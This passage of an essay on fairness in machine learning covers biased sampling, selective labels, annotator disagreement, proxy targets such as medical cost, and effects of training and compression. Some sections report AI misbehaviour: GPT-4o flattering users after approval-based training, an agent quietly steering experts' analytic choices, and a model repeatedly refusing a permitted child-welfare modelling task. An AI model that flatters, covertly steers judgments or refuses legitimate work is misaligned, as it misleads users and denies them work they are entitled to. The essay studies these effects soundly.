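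### Features and categories

Besides choosing whom to include, people choose what to record about them. Suppose that among students with the same grades, two thirds have no job and one third work at night. Of those without a job, 80% finish, compared with 50% of the night workers. If the records omit jobs, the best prediction for each student is a 70% chance of finishing, which is too high for the night workers and too low for the others. Adding more students to the data will not separate the two groups. The college would have to ask about jobs, and so collect more private information about every student.

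A feature can also carry less information about some people than about others. Buolamwini and Gebru note that camera makers calibrated default settings for lighter skin, so photographs of darker faces may come out badly exposed. A badly exposed photograph gives a program less information about the face, even if it has as many pixels as a well-exposed one.

Categories limit both what a model can answer and what a test can detect. The programs in *Gender Shades* gave everyone one of two labels, so they had no correct answer for a person who is neither male nor female. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels for their own photographs, judging from names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that this did not adequately represent gender. They classified people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. The dermatologists' scale they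 chose has six types, but three describe people usually seen as white, which leaves three for most of the world. They mention an earlier study that found no effect of ethnicity on gender classification, using two categories, "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". An average over a group as mixed as "non-Caucasian" can easily conceal poor results for some of its members.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

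A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determined which cases have a label. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts 600, and 60 of those fail to repay. The records show a default rate of 10%. If the lender had accepted everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if all 400 refused applicants had repaid, to 46%, if none had. The range would be the same for a million applicants in the same proportions.

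Builders of lending models often assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded features. This assumption fails if the loan officer used information that is not in the file. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. After interviewing them, the officer accepts 40, of whom 36 repay, and refuses 60, of whom 30 would have repaid. A model trained on the accepted applicants would estimate a 90% chance of repayment for such a file, when the true figure is 66%. A model can also underestimate repayment. If the officer refused nearly everyone from one district out of prejudice, the training data would contain hardly any records that could show the prejudice to be mistaken.

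The lender could learn more by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. Some of them would default, which would cost the lender money and could leave the borrowers with debts and a bad credit record. Someone would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth these harms.

Developers who lack data on outcomes can also use past decisions as labels. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that did this in the 1980s. The school used earlier admissions files to build a program for sorting applications, and the program reproduced the selectors' discrimination against women and people with an immigrant background. Every past applicant had a label, but it recorded the selectors' decision rather than whether the applicant would have made a good doctor.

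### Labels on which people disagree

Many of the labels developers use for language models are opinions, such as whether a remark is insulting. Developers usually ask several people, known as annotators, and often keep the majority's answer. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) argues that majority voting erases the views of particular groups. Suppose a remark insults a group that makes up 30% of annotators, and everyone in that group sees the insult but nobody else does. A majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators would then label the remark insulting only 16% of the time. The framework instead predicts how people from different groups would judge a remark about a particular group, and it can give priority to the people the remark might hurt.

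Annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group that a text was about with annotators who did not. Outsiders rated texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated some other content as less toxic. A filter trained on outsiders' labels might therefore delete remarks that members of a group consider harmless.

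Members of a group may disagree, so hiring one annotator from each group would not settle what that group thinks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement between annotators of 0.27 for a dataset of toxicity ratings and 0.24 for one of safety ratings, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators' demographics helped considerably in predicting the toxicity ratings but were of little help with the safety ratings. Deas and colleagues recruited three annotators, all native speakers of African American Language with a background in linguistics, who agreed no better than chance about which texts were stereotyped.

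Majority labels are defensible when annotators are applying a fixed rule, because a disagreement may then be a mistake. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, accepts a single label in that case but not when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. The survey found that 78 datasets, more than half of the total, include no information about who the annotators were. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several newer datasets that include much more, such as PRISM, which collects preferences about language models' answers from participants in 75 countries and records their age, education, religion and many other details. Such information shows whose opinions went into the labels, but developers still have to decide how to combine those opinions.

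### Did the people in the data agree?

Developers who crawl the web do not normally ask the people who wrote the pages for permission. Gururangan and colleagues also collected articles by student journalists, many of them minors, without asking permission, so they used the articles only for testing and did not publish the collection. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather keep their work out of language models, so having it filtered out is not always a loss. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more African American Language without its speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk.

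Requiring consent can make training data less representative. If 80% of one group agree to take part but only 40% of another group of the same size do, the data will contain twice as many people from the first. Builders can even up the numbers by asking more people from the second group, but those who agree may still differ from those who refuse.

The people who refuse may have good reasons. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found American police were more likely to run face recognition searches on African Americans than on other people. Better software might protect African Americans from false matches, but it would also make them easier to track.

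### Would more data solve the problem?

The usual reply to all these worries is that datasets keep growing and the errors will average out. Some of them will. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of an estimate from *n* independent records into two parts:

> bias² + variance/*n*

Variance measures how much individual records differ from one another, so its contribution to error shrinks as records accumulate. Collecting more records in the same way does not reduce statistical bias. In the earlier example, the standard error was 4 percentage points with 100 people. It would be 0.4 points with 10,000 and 0.04 with a million. If the collection method also made every estimate 5 points too high, the estimate from a million people would still be 5 points too high, and its tiny standard error would make it look trustworthy.

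More data helps when a group has too few cases, provided the new records include that group. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* cites an argument that, in this situation, developers should collect more data rather than constrain the model. Extra ratings also help if annotators' errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. But a larger sample will not include people whom the collection method always misses, add a feature that nobody records, split a category that lumps different people together, or show what refused borrowers would have done. More annotators can even make the result worse. In the voting example, raising the number of annotators from five to 25 cuts the chance of the label "insulting" from 16% to about 2%. Fixing these faults requires different data or a different way of using the data.

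Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, argues that more data about human behaviour can be worse than less, because a model trained on everybody learns average behaviour. He would have developers select data from the people who are most competent at a task or most morally mature. This seems sensible for self-driving cars, which should presumably learn from careful drivers, but it is much riskier where people disagree about what counts as good. Hagendorff observes that social position is largely inherited and strongly influences how people use technology, so a search for the "best" people could easily select the most privileged. For example, the filter GPT-3's developers used to find good writing gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier areas.

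## What is decided when a target is chosen for optimisation?

Even with complete and well-sampled data, builders have to choose which column the model should predict. They usually start from an aim that no column records, such as finding good employees or patients who need help. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an employer who wants software to sort job applications and must first define a good employee. This could be the person who sells the most or the person who is never late. If poorer staff live further from work and depend on unreliable transport, they will be late more often. A model trained on punctuality would then count against poorer applicants, including some who would do the job best. This could happen even if the attendance records were accurate and nobody intended it.

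### From an aim to a number

For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team as it turned business aims into prediction problems. They found that the people involved negotiated the definition of the problem and kept revising it, rarely with ethics explicitly in mind. A team can choose a target simply because the database already has a column for it.

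*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses terms from the social sciences. A construct is a property, such as creditworthiness or need for care, that people cannot observe directly and infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the number used to represent a construct measures what its users take it to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach list several ways to check a measure, most of which apply easily to the Ontario college's target of completing the programme on time. One is to ask whether the measure covers the whole construct, since on-time completion leaves out what students learned. Another is to compare it with other measures of the same thing, such as later employment. The measure may also reflect something it shouldn't, such as family income, since students who run out of money count as unsuccessful. Finally, one can ask what happens once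 people act on the measure. A college that judges itself by completion might make its courses easier.

A little algebra shows which faults matter. Write the recorded target as *y* = *h* + *e*, where *h* is the construct, expressed on the same scale, and *e* is the measurement error. A model trained with squared error estimates the average of *y* among people with the same features *x*. If E[· | *x*] stands for that average, then

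> E[*y* | *x*] = E[*h* | *x*] + E[*e* | *x*]

If errors are as likely to be too high as too low for everybody, the last term is zero and the model learns the construct. An error of the same size for everyone is also harmless if people use the model only to rank. But if the measurement tends to be too low for some people in particular, the model learns the shortfall as though it were a fact about them.

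### Cost of care in place of need for care

The best-documented example comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and because these are expensive, they use software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Outsiders can rarely see more than such a product's scores, but these researchers also had its inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records.

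The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

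Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Counts of diagnoses can mislead because patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

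However, the software's scores predicted costs almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The problem was that less was spent on Black patients with similar needs, on average $1,801 less per year than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. In the notation above, *e* was lower for Black patients, so a model that predicted costs accurately necessarily understated their illness. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, presumably because past claims already reflected the lower spending.

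The researchers then tested how much of this came from the target. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
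| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The models differed much less in how well they identified expensive or sick patients, so an engineer comparing them by ordinary measures of accuracy might have thought the choice of target unimportant.

Summaries of the study often cite a larger effect, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients identified automatically. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so the figures in the table are a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

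The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors who saw the original scores had corrected much less of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

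The manufacturer had sensible reasons to choose cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker patients generally cost more. But care programmes save money mainly by preventing crises, so even someone interested only in the budget has a reason to prefer avoidable cost. The hospitals also assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test that assumption, and it could be false even if need were measured better.

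### Pain as the patient reports it

Whereas the new target in the hospital case was a clinical measure, a study of arthritic knees replaced a clinical measure with the patients' own account. Doctors commonly use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade to judge the severity of arthritis from an X-ray. According to Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, researchers developed this scale decades ago on a white British population. Black patients, and patients with less money or education, report more pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress or heavier work, or from something inside the knee that the grade misses.

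In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported. A model trained to copy doctors' grades would also have missed whatever those grades miss. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the study used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 from another 1,295 people to check the results. About a fifth of the patients were Black.

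Black patients reported worse pain on average, and the researchers measured how far this racial gap shrank when they compared patients with equally severe arthritis. It shrank by 9% when they used doctors' grades to measure severity and by 43% when they used the network's scores. HealthITAnalytics reports in *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities* that doctors' grades explained 16% of the pain gap by income and 8% of the gap by education.

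The network may well detect painful damage that doctors overlook, since stress and heavy work leave no direct trace on an X-ray unless they have changed the knee. But it could also shrink the unexplained gap by inferring race. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can often tell a patient's race from an X-ray, even though doctors cannot. A network that did this could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any source of pain. Grote and Keeling note that Pierson and colleagues do not explain causally what the network detects, and that its workings are hard to interpret.

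The choice of target still made an important difference, because it let patients' testimony count as evidence against the scale. The usual practice would have assumed the scale was correct and looked for something about the patients to explain the remaining pain. Relying on testimony seems right for measuring pain, since nobody is better placed than the patient to report it. If the question were who should have surgery, reported pain would again be a proxy, and someone would need to check whether patients with high scores do better after an operation.

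### Outcomes that earlier decisions have changed

A target can also mislead when someone has acted to change the outcome. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a lower risk for those with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had given these patients intensive care, and fewer of them died as a result. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home patients with asthma who needed that care to survive.

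This is decision dependency, the effect of past decisions on the outcomes in the data. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set it out for the hotlines on which people in the United States report suspected child abuse or neglect. A worker either screens a report in, which leads to an investigation and possibly services for the family, or screens it out. Let *X* be what the file holds, let *T* be 1 if the worker screened the report in and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* record whether someone reported the child again within six months. Ordinary training estimates

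> E[*Y* | *X*]

which is the average recorded outcome under the decisions that workers actually made. But the worker on the telephone needs to know the danger of doing nothing. Write *Y*(0) for the outcome a child would have if screened out. The quantity the worker needs is

> E[*Y*(0) | *X*]

An invented example shows how much the recorded rate of new reports can differ from the risk without intervention. Suppose 100 children have one kind of file, and half of them would be reported to the hotline again if nobody stepped in. Workers screened in 60 of them, and services cut the rate among those 60 to 20%. The records show 12 new reports from the 60 and 20 from the other 40, or 32% overall. Another 100 children have a different kind of file. Workers screened all of them out, and 40% were reported again. A model trained on these records rates the second group as higher risk. Without intervention,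 the first group would be in more danger (50% against 40%), but the model ranks it lower because services reduced its new reports.

The repair can be simple. Under certain assumptions,

> E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

so the builder can train only on children whom workers screened out. In the example, this gives the correct 50% and 40%. The builder can also train on everybody with *T* as a feature and set it to 0 when predicting, or give the screened-out cases weights that make up for the missing ones.

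The formula works only if every kind of file includes some children whom workers screened out. It also assumes that, among children with identical files, the decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. That assumption fails when an experienced worker responds to fear in a caller's voice, just as it did with the loan officer's interviews. If workers screen in the children who sound most at risk, those left in the training data will make the whole group look safer than it is. No test on the recorded data alone can rule this out, so builders have to ask the workers how they decide.

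### When an AI agent picks the target

Analysts increasingly give such work to language models, which then make some of the choices that Passi and Barocas watched people negotiate. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in three settings where earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes: child welfare, enrolment in a care programme, and job training. The researchers varied how much the request explained and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model checked whether the code would estimate the outcome without intervention, and its results closely matched a human check on a sample. The table shows how often the code would estimate that outcome for three of the seven kinds of request.

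| Models | What the request explained | Child welfare | Job training | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models | Only the task and the data | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Six older models | Also how the intervention affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Six older models | The target, the assumption and the procedure | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Five newer models | Only the task and the data | 23% | 78% | 2% |
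| Five newer models | Also how the intervention affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Five newer models | The target, the assumption and the procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, the models mostly missed the problem. Zhang and Coston suspect that they did better on job training because causal inference researchers have discussed that dataset for decades, and the training data may have included that discussion. In 57% of the newer models' unguided responses on child welfare, the explanation acknowledged that screening affects outcomes, but the code did not account for it. Most of those responses warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention, but an analyst who only ran the code would miss the warning.

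The unguided requests never stated which outcome the client cared about, so a model that predicted the recorded outcome had, in a sense, done what was asked. Zhang and Coston did not give the same requests to human analysts, who might also have missed the problem. Only 0.9% of records in the health-care data came from enrolled patients, so the two quantities would have been nearly the same for most patients, though the difference could be larger among the very sick if enrolment was concentrated among them. The results are encouraging for anyone who knows what to ask, because a plain description of the setting, with no formulas, was enough for the newer models.

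Even the most complete request left some problems unsolved. The health-care task used cost as its outcome, so even a perfect answer predicted what patients would cost without the programme, which is a poor measure of how ill they would be. Many responses also omitted the assumptions their method depended on. Among responses that followed the instruction to train only on untreated cases, 2.4% from the older models and 21.1% from the newer ones named at least one assumption. One older model, GPT-5 Sol, declined 43 times to build the child-welfare model, which settled whether to predict at all, at least until the analyst asked again.

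Human analysts are supposed to catch a bad choice of target, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on whether they do. Fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour evaluating an advisory service for an imaginary farming cooperative, using a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs). They made four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them: whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, which comparison method to use, which farms to cover, and whether large producers should count for more. For each decision, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden instruction also required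 the agent to stay honest and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts took the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Zhang and Coston cite a figure of 92% for the outcome measure, the choice closest to picking a target. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, while only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's preference about the final recommendation, to expand the service or end it, had a smaller effect that could have been chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips behind the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, against 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion more through what it proposes to measure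 than through its final recommendation.

Both options were defensible by design, so the analysts did not necessarily choose badly. The agent also improved their work in other respects. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports serious errors of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. However, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a study of 20 professionals doing a data-science task, found that those who delegated more of the task finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

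The larger concern is uniformity. When fifty analysts independently choose a measure of productivity, their choices will differ, and readers can see from the disagreement that the question is open. If the analysts all use one agent with a habitual preference, they may agree only because of that preference. The preferences in the experiment were random, so they cancelled out across participants, but an ordinary product's preferences would not.

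### Targets that a system maximises

A hospital's risk score does not by itself change how ill anyone is, but a social media feed chooses what people see in order to raise the number it predicts. Suppose the feed measures each post's value to the reader by engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and shares. Picking the posts with the highest predicted engagement favours valuable posts, but it also favours posts whose engagement overstates their value. The more posts the system has to choose from, the more of these it can find. Economists call a general version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

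Someone also has to decide how much each kind of engagement counts. The ranking model code that Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like that was equally probable. Angry and friendly replies had the same weight.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested the effects on Twitter users. They collected posts the algorithm had chosen for each participant and a chronological feed of the most recent posts from accounts the participant followed, then asked the participant about both. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said its political posts made them feel worse about the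 other side. Users did not prefer these political posts to those in the chronological feed, so engagement was a poor measure here even of what they said they wanted.

Survey answers are also a proxy, and defenders of engagement can argue that people's behaviour is better evidence of their tastes than what they tell a researcher. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility but may have leaned further towards the user's own political side. A platform that changed targets would still have to decide how much exposure to political opponents is good for people who do not ask for it.

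Language models have a similar problem when developers train them for approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. People do sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. (Reward models can also inherit prejudices from the people whose preferences they learn.)

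OpenAI had made several changes at once, so its account cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed. During testing, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. The trial, like the new reward, measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal the problems with using approval as a target.

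Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about what happens when a target leaves something out. They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, all of which people value, so that true utility *U* rises with each of them. The system maximises a proxy *Ũ* that rises with only the first *J* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited. A cost function *C*, which also rises with every attribute, must stay within a budget, and no attribute *s*ₖ can fall below some minimum *b*ₖ. The system's problem is therefore to

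> maximise *Ũ*(*s*₁, …, *s*_J) subject to *C*(*s*₁, …, *s*_L) ≤ 0 and *s*ₖ ≥ *b*ₖ for every *k*

At any solution, each omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been a solution.

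Whether people end up worse off overall depends on how much they lose as the omitted attribute declines. Suppose a feed has 10 units of effort to divide between entertainment *a* and accuracy *b*, and is optimised for entertainment alone. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The feed starts with one unit of each, so utility is 0. Putting the eight spare units into entertainment raises *a* to 9 and utility to 2.2. Any further increase in entertainment must take effort away from accuracy. At *a* = 9.9 and *b* = 0.1, utility is back to about 0, and at *a* = 9.99 and *b* = 0.01 it is −2.3 and still falling. An even split would have given 3.2. Early success with a proxy is therefore poor evidence about what will happen under harder optimisation.

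The theorem's assumptions do not always hold. One is that neglecting an omitted attribute frees something the system can use elsewhere. If accurate posts were also the most entertaining, a target that omitted accuracy would still protect it. The system must also be able to shift resources and must keep optimising, whereas many predictive models only produce a list for a person to read. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two solutions, preventing the system from changing attributes that the target omits or letting people revise the target as they see the results. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update was a crude example of the second.

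### When a proxy will do

Every target in these examples is a proxy, including the better ones. Counts of chronic conditions depend on diagnosis, and pain scores depend on how people fill in a questionnaire. Being a proxy is therefore no objection to a target by itself, and refusing to use proxies would mean giving up measurement. People who rely on judgement use proxies too. A doctor who estimates need by how often a patient comes in is using one that nobody has written down or checked. A proxy only has to be good enough for the decision at hand. For ranking people, this means putting them in roughly the same order as the construct would.

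The hospital study shows how to find out whether a target is misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues took a second measure of illness and compared it across groups, among people with equal scores on the first measure and near the threshold at which the hospital acted. If a second measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, collecting it for a sample can still be useful. The Ontario college, for instance, could telephone a few hundred of the students it recorded as unsuccessful and ask whether they had graduated somewhere else. If many had, and more in some groups than in others, the college would know that its target is misleading and for which groups.

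Another check that takes little effort is to train models on several plausible targets and compare whom they select. If they select much the same people, the choice of target matters little. If the composition of the selected group changes, as it did when the hospital researchers moved from cost to illness, someone ought to choose the target deliberately. Builders should also ask who acted on the people in the data before the outcome occurred, and whether anyone could raise the number without improving what it stands for. A proxy that passes these checks needs checking again when more depends on it, because people and ranking systems will then be more likely to exploit its weaknesses.

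These checks test whether a number measures what its users mean by it, but not whether they have chosen the right aim. Zhang and Coston point out that an employment service can give training to those with the worst prospects or to those who would gain the most from it. Suppose one jobseeker would earn $8,000 a year without training and $9,000 with it, and another would earn $14,000 without it and $19,000 with it. A service that prioritises people with the lowest expected earnings without training, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], trains the first. A service that prioritises those with the largest expected gain, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(1) is what a person would earn with training, trains the second. Even if both services measured their targets perfectly, they could still disagree about who deserves the place.

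## Does the learning method add values once data and target are fixed?

A college that has settled on its records and its definition of success may still face ethical choices in how it trains a model. In June 2020 people quarrelled publicly over whether training only finds patterns already present in the data. The quarrel began after someone gave a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama to PULSE, a research system that turns blurred faces into sharp ones, and it returned the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased".

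The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, followed the exchange message by message. LeCun explained that the system had learned from photographs of mostly white people, and predicted that training it on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms could not just be reduced to dataset bias. LeCun answered that he had never said "only", and listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people use the system. But he maintained that data were the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks now learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design features by hand and introduced bias in doing so.

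LeCun had a good case about the data. VentureBeat reported that an analysis of part of the training set found far more white men and women than Black women. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, PULSE's developers retrained the system on more diverse photographs, and its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. But the method mattered too, because PULSE searches the possible outputs of a face generator for one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk, and many different faces will match. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same generator, started the search from different random points, and got more varied faces, including more that were not white.

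El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of LeCun's critics, chose a weaker example, arguing that a loss based on average error would make almost everyone look white, while one based on median error might make more people look Black. Suppose that 70% of the faces matching a blurred picture have light skin, scored 1, and 30% have dark skin, scored 0. As in the student example, squared error gives the mean, 0.7, and absolute error gives the median, which is 1. The loss does change the answer, but here absolute error produces a lighter face than squared error, the opposite of what El Mhamdi suggested.

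Hooker's *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”* (2021) is the fullest reply to the view that a model merely reflects its data. Hooker argues that some design choices do less harm than others, and that changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. Correcting the data is also demanding because builders must know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for them, a point that *Bias in the Machine?* restates.

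Two of Hooker's examples are the length of training and differential privacy. A network tends to learn common patterns early and rare ones late, so stopping early saves money but makes the model less accurate on unusual cases. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the model, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. The model can still learn a pattern found in 100,000 records, but may miss one found in only 50. Protecting everyone's privacy equally may therefore make the model least accurate for the smallest groups.

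*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes in 2020. The boards had not hired enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so there was no error to correct, and the same rule does no harm at a conference registration desk. The boards were not training a model, but the case shows that a neutral-looking procedure applied to correct data can put one group at a disadvantage.

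### Average error and worst-group error

The usual training rule adds up the errors over everybody. Suppose a population contains 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the family of candidate models offers two rules:

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 85 (8.5%) |
| Rule 2 | 108 (12%) | 15 (15%) | 123 (12.3%) |

Training that minimises average error picks Rule 1. Training that minimises the error rate of whichever group fares worst picks Rule 2, because its worst group error rate is 15%, compared with 40% under Rule 1. The data, the target and the candidate rules are the same in both cases. Moving from Rule 1 to Rule 2 spares 25 people in group B and harms 63 in group A. More data about these people would not show whether that is a good exchange.

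The weights *w* in the training rule quantify the disagreement. If each error in group B counts *w* times as much as an error in group A, Rule 1 scores 45 + 40*w* and Rule 2 scores 108 + 15*w*. Rule 2 has the lower score when *w* is above 2.52. Anyone who minimises unweighted average error here is treating an error in group B as less than 2.52 times as bad as one in group A, whether or not they have thought about it.

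LeCun's remedy for unbalanced data was to equalise how often each category appears during training. Showing the model every record from group B nine times does this, and has the same effect on the total as setting *w* to nine. One engineer objected that this was "also an algorithmic choice". The remedy can correctly be described as a change to either the data or the method, so a dispute about which is to blame may have no answer.

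Minimising the worst group's error also has drawbacks. If outcomes in group B are hard for any model to predict, the method may give up a lot of accuracy in group A for a tiny gain in group B. The result also depends on how people define the groups, since a model that does equally well for men and women can still do badly for older women. A more flexible family of models can sometimes avoid the conflict. It might contain a rule with 5% errors in group A and 15% in group B, which both methods would select over either of the original two. Builders should therefore look for a better family of models before accepting more errors in one group to reduce errors in another.

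### Compression

Developers often shrink a trained network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning deletes the connections or layers that seem to contribute least, and quantisation stores the network's numbers less precisely. Neither requires new data or a new target. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that image classifiers can be made much smaller with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but that the smaller classifiers do worse on particular images. People also found those images harder to classify.

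In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond, removed between 30% and 99% of the connections, and compared error rates by age and gender. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarises the result as evidence that compression can amplify bias. It also cites Tran and colleagues, who attribute the effect partly to how far each group lies from the decision boundary. If a classifier acts on scores above 0.5, lowering scores by 0.02 changes the decision for someone who scored 0.51 but not for someone who scored 0.95. More decisions will therefore change in a group with many members near the boundary.

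In language models, compression can harm common cases more than rare ones. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models to see whether rare facts suffer more than common ones. On the main set of questions, the models usually lost a larger share of their correct answers about common facts. After one mild form of pruning, a model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of those about better-known ones. It still did best on famous subjects because it had started with a large lead there. A second set of questions gave a less consistent pattern, so greater harm to rare cases is a risk that should be tested for rather than assumed.

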